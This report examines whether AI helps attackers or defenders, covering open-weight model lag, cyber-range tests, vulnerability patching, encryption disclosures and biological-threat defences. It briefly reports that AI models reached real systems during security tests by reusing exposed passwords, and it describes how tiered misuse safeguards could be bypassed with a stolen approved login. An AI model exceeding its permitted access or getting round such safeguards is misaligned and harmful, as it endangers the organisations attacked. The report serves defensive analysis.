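The lag is the time between the releases of two models with similar test scores. Edwards and Emberson think their figure may be too low, partly because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The leading companies also don't release some of their best models. However, AISI may have slightly overestimated the lag, because it probably underestimated the open-weight models. It made no special effort to get the most out of them, whereas an attacker would.

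The adaptation buffer starts when defenders are warned about a capability, which may happen before or after its first release. Software companies get extra months to prepare if a developer discovers the capability in testing and tells them at once, while a hospital that first hears of it on the news may lose some of that time.

Not everyone who downloads a model can run it, either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a laptop, so an attacker would have to rent powerful computers. But once the hardware is available, running an open-weight model can be very cheap. AISI estimated that a long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the cost of one with Anthropic's.

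The number of months by which open-weight models trail the frontier doesn't show how large a jump defenders have to prepare for. If AI progress became twice as fast and open-weight models stayed six months behind, defenders would have the same six months to prepare for a jump twice as large.

Defenders may not be able to use the time the lag gives them. Some organisations are too poor to adopt AI defences at all. Open-weight models could help these organisations, because defenders can download them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

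## Cyber security in 2026: the same AI used to attack and to defend

A ransomware gang and the hospital it targets can now use the same AI models to search for weaknesses, so cyber security is the fullest real test of whether defence can keep up. By December 2026, AI had become much better at breaking into networks and had helped defenders find record numbers of flaws. Fixing those flaws and getting the fixes installed went much more slowly.

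### One flaw from discovery to repair

Imagine a flaw in a small open-source library that opens image files. Two volunteers maintain the library. A web browser uses it, and so does the program that displays scans in a hospital.

A researcher finds the flaw, checks that it is real and tells the volunteers privately. Somebody writes a patch. The volunteers check that the patch works and breaks nothing else, then publish a new version. The browser company and the hospital's supplier each build it into their own product and test it again. The browser then updates itself on people's computers, while the hospital's IT staff have to find an evening when they can take the scan viewer offline.

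AI can search the code, demonstrate the problem and draft a patch within hours, but the later steps still depend on the volunteers' free time, the supplier's test schedule and the hospital's permission to switch something off. The invented figures below show why faster work on the early steps may not be enough.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm and report the flaw | 10 days | 3 days |
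| Write a patch | 5 days | 1 day |
| Review and publish the patch | 20 days | 20 days |
| Install it in the browser | 7 days | 7 days |
| Install it at the hospital | 180 days | 180 days |
| Attacker turns the published patch into an attack | 30 days | 1 day |
| Browser users exposed after publication | 0 days | 6 days |
| Hospital exposed after publication | 150 days | 179 days |

AI shortens the hospital's 215-day wait for a repair by 11 days. But attackers can learn where the flaw was from a published patch, and AI lets them use that information 29 days sooner. The hospital is therefore exposed for longer than before, and browser users, who used to be safe, are exposed for most of a week. These figures assume that attackers using AI need one day to turn a patch into an attack. That is a guess, but it is plausible because an open-weight model has built attacks on Firefox from repairs that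 users had not yet received.

The table leaves out the main benefit to defenders. AI may find a flaw that criminals would otherwise have found first and used in secret for years, and the danger from that flaw ends permanently once everyone has installed the patch. The drawback is a risky period after each patch is released, which lasts longest for whoever installs it last.

Shared code adds another delay. If a browser and a hospital's software use the same library, and the browser company publishes its repair first, it reveals the flaw to anyone who wants to attack the hospital. Everyone who uses the library therefore has to agree on a publication date. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more of these joint disclosures because researchers with AI tools are all auditing the same foundational code.

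Defenders could try to automate the later steps too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts they can do so as freely as attackers. An attacker's program gets immediate feedback on whether it has worked. Defenders often don't, since a quiet month may be due to luck rather than good security. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off staff just as an attack would, so somebody has to weigh each action and answer for it.

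This argument is strong for replacing the software on a hospital ward, but weaker for actions that are easy to undo, such as disconnecting one suspicious laptop for an hour. Chismon himself suggests judging each action partly by how reversible it is. The NCSC is building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks, but he says nobody has yet worked out how to make such agents safe enough to act alone.

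### What the attack tests found

AISI measures models' attack ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

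| Reported | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

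The rise from 3 to 6 successful runs out of ten on the first range could be luck, since the sample is small. If it was real, a small improvement in reliability could explain it. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model never recovered from a mistake, its success rate per step would have risen from about 96% to about 98%. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which the older version had failed to solve. As AISI pointed out, both versions had the same name, so a jump in capability doesn't always come with a new release.

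Zero Energy is a much harder test. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and, unlike them, no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) found that both models still broke in without human help in every completed run. They were given only a goal, so they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built some of their own tools.

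GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, its immediate predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

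A test with a single pass mark can make progress look more abrupt than it is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of the same two generations on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, succeeded on 14% to 17% of the easy, medium and hard challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. The gain is still large, but less abrupt than the rise from zero on Zero Energy.

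OpenAI has a threshold for this kind of ability, called "Critical". A model meets it if it can find and build working attacks of every severity against many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general aim. AISI judged that its results supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the second criterion, and the challenges that GPT-6 Astra failed leave more doubt about the first.

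### Why beating a test network doesn't settle the balance

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past those safeguards, but someone who stole the weights would not, and neither would the developer's own agents if they misbehaved inside the company.

Automated protection ran on the network's machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms. A typical attack took more than 15 hours, so a security team that worked nights would have had a reasonable chance to notice it and cut it off. A mistake in setting up the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. One standard Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked the latest patches, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

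Some of the differences from real life made the test harder, though. Zero Energy was small and tidy, while an established company has forgotten servers, former employees' accounts and staff who click on malicious links, all of which an attacker could exploit. AISI also thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the agent's results.

The deeper problem is that a cyber range measures only the attacker's side of the offence-defence balance. It costs $168 to break into Zero Energy, but nobody has measured how much a defender would have to spend to make that attack fail. Defence is doing well if the same model could close the holes with one more day of work, but is in a terrible position if closing them would take a year and a new network. An informative experiment would let GPT-6.2 Astra strengthen the network, then have a second copy attack it, and vary how much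 each may spend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of the earlier Mythos results argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair objection to treating one model as unique, but it is little comfort to defenders, because it means that two companies had the capability.

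### What attackers did in practice

For months in 2026 the number of break-ins apparently didn't rise, though it should have if the tests were a good guide to real attacks. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. Early in November officials still saw none, although the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come.

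Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using software that security teams had designed to test their own networks, with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, but AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

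These reports don't give numbers, and a rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks overall, since some of the gangs may have started using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Still, the pattern fits the summer's accidents, when models from four American companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Attackers who can get in this way have no reason to spend money on a new flaw.

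This limits how much defenders can gain from finding software flaws. A company could repair every one and still lose its files to someone with a stolen login. It also means ordinary precautions, such as a second login check, would stop many of the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC has seen.

### What defenders did with the same tools

The best controlled test of AI defence predates the current models. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether automated systems could protect widely used open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, and the competing systems had to find and patch them without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems together found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. They also found some flaws that nobody had planted.

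The gap between those two percentages matters if attackers have the same tools. In a program with 100 flaws, an attacker using such systems would find about 77, and the defender would have repaired 61. If both sides find the same flaws, the attacker could still use 16. If they search independently, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker could still use about 30. The results are impressive for machines working alone, but a defender would still need people to deal with the unrepaired flaws.

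Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders a lead. When Anthropic launched it on 7 April, about 50 organisations got early access to Mythos Preview so they could search their own code for flaws before attackers had anything as good. By early June they had found more than 10,000 (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). Anthropic later put the total between April and July at 129,000 or more verified flaws (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). It expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

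Those are large numbers, but they count discoveries. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products quietly, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 129,000 flaws are gone. Anthropic does publish figures for the part of the work that it does on open-source software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, gives the position on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
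| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had told them about, and one in sixty of everything on the list. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, 15 of them since early September, when the list grew by almost 12,000. That figure leaves out patches that Anthropic's public list doesn't yet mark as fixed, so the higher count of 629 is the better estimate. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, so it has some interest in the result. But by either count, far more flaws have been found than fixed.

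Anthropic says that human checking limits the pace. In October it offered open-source projects a scanner that can send them unchecked reports on request, and nearly 5,000 such reports have gone out. This shifts the work of checking from Anthropic's reviewers to the projects' volunteers. Of 34 published reports about curl, a tool that a huge number of devices use to transfer data, its maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine.

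Curl now receives so many reports that it accepts those of low and medium severity only in public. That is a sensible way for a small team to cope, but it lets attackers read those reports as soon as the maintainers can. Checking reports carefully before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have already fixed 80% of them.

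VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but the low count could also mean that defenders patched the flaws in time or that attackers had easier ways in. Most published flaws are never used in a known attack, whoever finds them.

More worryingly, VulnCheck also reports that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. It thinks other people are finding the same flaws while those flaws wait for attention. If so, searches overlap a good deal. That would weaken Rescorla's old argument that patching achieves little because attackers probably won't find the same flaws, and it would make a long queue of unrepaired flaws more dangerous.

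AI can both find flaws and write patches, so repair should speed up. Horne said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). However, The Hacker News cites work by two security companies showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so somebody still has to read the patches.

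### Who counts as a defender

Tools that help a security team find its own flaws would also help attackers, so Anthropic sets customers' level of access by their purpose. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks, the safeguards for customers without approval blocked all 50. Approved defenders can get more access for work such as analysing malicious software, but the safeguards at that level still blocked 46. Teams approved to carry out practice attacks get a higher level of access, where the safeguards blocked none of the tasks. The model completed 34 of them, the same number as with no safeguards.

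The lower level looks like a good compromise because it gives defenders useful help while withholding most of the attack capability. At the higher level, preventing misuse depends on checking customers and protecting their accounts. A criminal who steals a login from an approved testing company has the full capability until someone notices the theft.

### Proofs that some attacks can't work

A mathematical proof can show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind, which finding flaws one at a time cannot do. In formal verification, someone writes down exactly what a program must never do and proves that the program never does it. A simple, trusted proof checker then checks every step. The method is old but takes a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

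In October, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the proof impossible. If this becomes routine, it would bring defenders closer than anything else in this section to leaving attackers no flaws to find.

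But a proof covers only the property that was proved. One kind of proof in the project shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of chip, with inputs up to a set size. It doesn't rule out mistakes in the program's logic, such as letting the wrong person open a file, which would need a separate proof.

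The proofs also assume that the chip and the tools that build the program work as described. When the volunteers change the code, someone has to prove the new version. A proof doesn't protect a hospital that runs a version of the library from 2019, or stop an employee from giving away a password.

### Organisations and countries that get protection last

The organisations most likely to run that old version are what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations" in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). These organisations depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Murphy and Stone point out that this has sometimes been reasonable. Attackers may ignore an organisation with little worth stealing, so spending more on security looks like a waste.

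AI changes that calculation by making attacks cheaper. An attack is worth making, for someone who cares only about money, if

$$p \times G > c$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is what the attacker gains and *c* is the cost of trying. Suppose that a small clinic would pay a ransom of $20,000, and that an attack has a 5% chance of working. The attacker can expect $1,000. If a skilled person has to spend a week on the attack, at a cost of $5,000, the clinic is safe because it isn't worth the trouble. If an AI agent can do it for $200, the clinic becomes a target, along with every other clinic like it, even though the attack is no more likely to succeed.

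Murphy and Stone add that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough. Attackers will be able to use new flaws sooner after they become known, so by the time a clinic learns to install patches as quickly as a good bank does now, the safe period for installing them will have shrunk. They are right about the direction of this change, although nobody knows the values of *p*, *G* and *c* for most organisations. Clinics that use a cloud service may do better than this suggests, because the service installs patches for them.

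Companies and officials have given similar warnings. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies said that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk. In November, the NCSC said that a habit of buying "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

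Whole countries can be in the clinic's position. A company decides who gets early access to its best model, and governments increasingly limit releases too. A country outside the chosen group still benefits when Microsoft or the Linux project repairs software that everyone uses, but it gets no such help with its own software, like a tax system that a local contractor wrote 15 years ago. Its defenders may have to search that code for flaws with an open-weight model several months behind the best, while a hostile state searches it with a more advanced model of its own.

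Early access for a few can therefore protect many people and still leave some countries worse off than their enemies. Sharing the strongest models more widely would help those countries, but each new recipient adds another place the capability could leak from. A less risky option is for the companies with access to search other countries' important software for flaws on request and report what they find. Somebody would still have to pay for the repairs, and a government may not want a foreign company to see the code that runs its power grid.

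### Weaknesses in encryption

In December the argument over who should know about a flaw turned to encryption, which protects online banking, private messages and much else. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some methods used to secure internet traffic are weaker than people had thought. The flaw is in the mathematics, so an ordinary patch can't fix it, and organisations have to switch to methods based on different mathematics.

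Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries openly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the timing. The internet was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and it is much better to find a new method's weaknesses before everyone adopts it.

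Publication also let other people check the results. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see that it worked. The AES result was subtler. A machine-checked proof can help in such cases, but Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, warns that an expert often still has to check that it proves the right statement.

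The later discoveries concern cryptography that people rely on now, and the companies told the US government about them privately. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised organisations to start moving to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed the discoveries and said that they posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The two companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

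The companies were probably right to hold back the method, because publishing it now would help attackers a great deal and add little to the repair. The usual argument for publishing a flaw is that defenders need the details to fix it, but here they mostly don't, because the replacement already exists and works the same way whatever the weakness is.

But secrecy has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are or work out which systems to replace first. A finance director who has to approve an expensive change may want better evidence than a press release. The partial disclosure also caused alarm, and a week of conflicting warnings unsettled the markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Even without details, attackers learned from the announcement that there were weaknesses to find.

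Withholding the method can only give defenders more time. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA disputed a New York Times report that it had asked the companies to pause their work on cryptography. The companies announced no pause, but they said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless the companies make exceptions, those safeguards could also hinder honest researchers who want to test replacements for that cryptography.

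For some information even an immediate switch would come too late. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt in the future, according to Chan (2026), in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Cryptographers who plan for quantum computers use a simple rule, named after the mathematician Michele Mosca, that applies here too. An organisation has a problem if

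$$S + M > T$$

where *S* is how many years its data must stay secret, *M* is how many years it needs to replace its encryption and *T* is how many years pass before an attacker can break the old kind. If a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and the replacement takes three, the old encryption has to hold for 23. Doing the work in six months would cut that only to twenty and a half years. It would greatly reduce the amount of new data at risk, but it would do nothing for records that someone has already copied.

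## Biological threats: why protection takes longer than attack

A software company can repair millions of computers overnight by sending out an update, but nobody can do that for people. If someone releases a new virus, scientists have to design a vaccine and test it on volunteers. Manufacturers then have to make it in huge quantities and get it to clinics, where nurses give it to one person at a time. Meanwhile the virus spreads without any further work from the attacker. A computer worm does that too, but a hospital can wipe an infected computer and restore it from a backup, which it can't do for a patient.

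### How fast an outbreak can grow

Suppose that each infected person infects two others five days later, so that the number of new cases doubles every five days. After *t* days it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/5}$$

If cases double every five days, they grow 64-fold in 30 days and about a millionfold in 100. After 165 days, one case would have become more than eight billion, more than the world's population, so the growth has to slow at some point.

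Real outbreaks usually slow down much earlier. People who have recovered are often immune for a while, so the virus meets fewer people it can infect. People who hear about an outbreak start avoiding crowds, often before any government tells them to, and health workers isolate patients and trace their contacts. A simple formula combines these effects:

$$R = R_0 \times s \times (1 - c)$$

*R₀* is the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune and nobody took precautions, *s* is the share of people who can still catch the disease, and *c* is the share of transmission that precautions prevent. The outbreak shrinks once *R* falls below one. The table shows the effect of precautions alone in the example, where *R₀* is 2 and almost nobody is immune yet.

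| Transmission prevented | People infected by each case | Growth in 30 days | Growth in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 64-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| 10% | 1.8 | 34-fold | 130,000-fold |
| 25% | 1.5 | 11-fold | 3,300-fold |
| 40% | 1.2 | 3-fold | 38-fold |
| 50% | 1 | none | none |

Even an imperfect precaution helps a great deal, because its effect compounds with each round of infection. One that prevents a quarter of transmission cuts new cases on day 100 by a factor of about 300.

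The 100 Days Mission, a plan that the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for approval within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. That would be much faster than for Covid-19, when Britain approved the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But if an outbreak had ten new cases when the 100 days began, and nothing stopped that number doubling every five days, it would have about ten million new cases when they ended, and most people would still be waiting for a dose.

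If precautions prevented 40% of transmission, the ten cases would have grown to only about 380 during the shorter wait, but to more than a million over 326 days. A faster vaccine is therefore most valuable when other measures are already slowing the virus's spread.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The first defence, before any outbreak, is for DNA suppliers to check orders and customers, because someone who wants to make a virus may need to order DNA. No federal rule required American suppliers to do this when Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. The essay cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order containing the sequence of a dangerous virus.

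The White House has since changed the rules with a policy issued on 5 November. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that NIST has tested, and report suspicious orders. The machines must not run jobs that the screening software hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

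The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress could close this gap, and NTI reports that major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy also leaves out machines that laboratories already own. Other countries set their own rules, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep access to American customers.

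Gaps in screening matter a great deal because an attacker needs only one careless supplier, whereas someone attacking a computer network has to get past every layer of defence. Funders of this work have set targets for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In a market of 38 suppliers, as in the MIT study, meeting the second target would still leave about four that failed. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore add the goal of keeping bad actors from finding out which suppliers those are.

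Screening also depends on knowing what to look for. NIST will maintain a list of worrying sequences and a method for recognising them. Both should work best for pathogens scientists already understand. A new pathogen designed with AI might not resemble anything on the list.

### Detecting an outbreak early

In the example above, every five days of earlier detection halves the number of cases health workers face when they start to respond. Doctors usually notice an outbreak when several patients have the same unusual illness. That can take weeks if the disease has a long incubation period or looks like flu at first.

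Laboratories can look for a pathogen sooner by testing sewage or samples from travellers. The cheapest tests search for specific known viruses. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for, but it costs more and someone still has to work out which of the unfamiliar sequences are dangerous.

Governments are still building these systems. The Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report, published in July, included a new national approach to biosurveillance. In October, Britain announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million from the government and companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity*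 (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat.

Detection does not protect anyone directly, so an earlier warning helps only if people act on it.

### Protective equipment and clean air

A well-fitting respirator filters out airborne particles whatever virus they carry. Ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light also work without anyone knowing the pathogen in advance. Society can therefore use an adaptation buffer to put these defences in place, whereas scientists can't finish a vaccine against a virus they haven't seen.

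This defence is simple, but its present state is poor. Hospitals ran short of masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and stockpiled disposable respirators eventually expire. Reusable ones last much longer, but few people outside hospitals and certain trades own one. Far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that may be safe to use in occupied rooms, is still uncommon, and researchers are studying its long-term effects and the ozone it can produce.

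These measures also have limits that money cannot remove. Clean air in offices does little to prevent infections at home, and neither clean air nor respirators stop diseases that spread through food or insects. People also get tired of wearing masks. But even partial protection would keep an outbreak far smaller while vaccine makers respond.

### Vaccines and treatments

Designing a vaccine can now take only days. Moderna settled on its Covid-19 vaccine design two days after the virus's sequence was published and gave the vaccine to the first volunteer about two months later. Most of the time after that went on testing whether it was safe and effective and on making enough of it.

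AI may speed up vaccine design further, but it can't make a volunteer's immune system respond sooner. A trial also has to run until enough participants have been exposed to the disease to show whether the vaccine works. Regulators could approve a vaccine on weaker evidence, such as antibody levels, but millions of healthy people might then receive a poor vaccine.

Some of the work can happen before an outbreak. Scientists can develop and test prototype vaccines for each family of viruses, then adapt one when a new virus in that family appears. Companies can keep factories ready, though somebody has to pay for them between outbreaks. Support for this work is unsteady. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type scientists can redesign fastest.

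Treatments have a similar problem. Antibodies usually target a particular pathogen, while broad antiviral drugs could be stockpiled in advance but may not work on the new virus. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

### Whether biology favours the attacker

Amodei argues that attackers have an advantage in biology because a contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless defenders respond extremely fast, most of the damage will happen before they can prevent it. Amodei supports all the defences above but expects limited results from them, at least until the technology improves, so he wants to rely mainly on preventing attacks, including through safeguards on AI models.

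The essay's second argument is that AI could enable more people to carry out an attack. At present, the few people skilled enough to make a biological weapon mostly have careers and a lot to lose, and very few of them want to kill strangers. If AI could guide an ordinary person through the process over weeks or months, a lack of skill would no longer stop the people who do want to.

Kapoor and Narayanan make the opposing case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, not Amodei. They accept that AI may make information easier to get, but argue that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and that society can intervene at each of these points without controlling AI development. It can screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts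 to try to get round these controls so that officials can fix the gaps.

Kapoor and Narayanan's obstacles mostly come before a pathogen is released and Amodei's asymmetry comes after, so both could be right. The asymmetry is hard to dispute for a disease that spreads quickly between people, but much weaker for one that doesn't, such as anthrax. It shows that prevention is valuable, but not that restricting AI models prevents more than controlling DNA and equipment does. Amodei calls DNA screening a complement to safeguards on models, which seems right given how incomplete screening still is.

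Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for months of laboratory work or may fear infecting themselves. Impatience and fear may well have prevented attacks, but a government cannot strengthen or check them, and they would have to stop every such person.

### Whether AI helps novices with laboratory work

Researchers can test how much protection the need for practical know-how gives, and the results depend heavily on whether they test people at a computer or in a laboratory.

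AI helps novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The AI models often did better on their own, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

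The largest laboratory trial found that AI helped much less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

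The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Anthropic had found a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 in an earlier trial, listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The laboratory trial doesn't quite rule out an effect that large, but it makes one look unlikely for hands-on work with the models of that time.

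One explanation is that reading instructions doesn't teach anyone to carry them out. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another in participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. In one task, the trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had also asked for wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

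The AI's bad advice contributed to the failures, but that barrier will shrink as models stop making such mistakes, and newer ones already avoid several of them. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right ones and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate covers only one task and is probably too high, since people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the lab.

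Basic skill may not be much of a barrier either. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates that novices can learn simple manual techniques and how to follow a protocol within weeks or months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. AI may matter most there, if it can supply some of that judgement. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in early 2025.

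The laboratory trial is therefore good evidence about the models it tested, which are now well over a year old, but weak evidence about current ones. Laboratory trials take months, so their results are often out of date by the time they appear. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many written biology tests no longer distinguish between models, while recent gains have come on the hardest tasks. In November the AI company Reflection published a small trial of its Beam model that tested only written plans and found nothing statistically significant. Its laboratory trials of more capable models were still at an early stage, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

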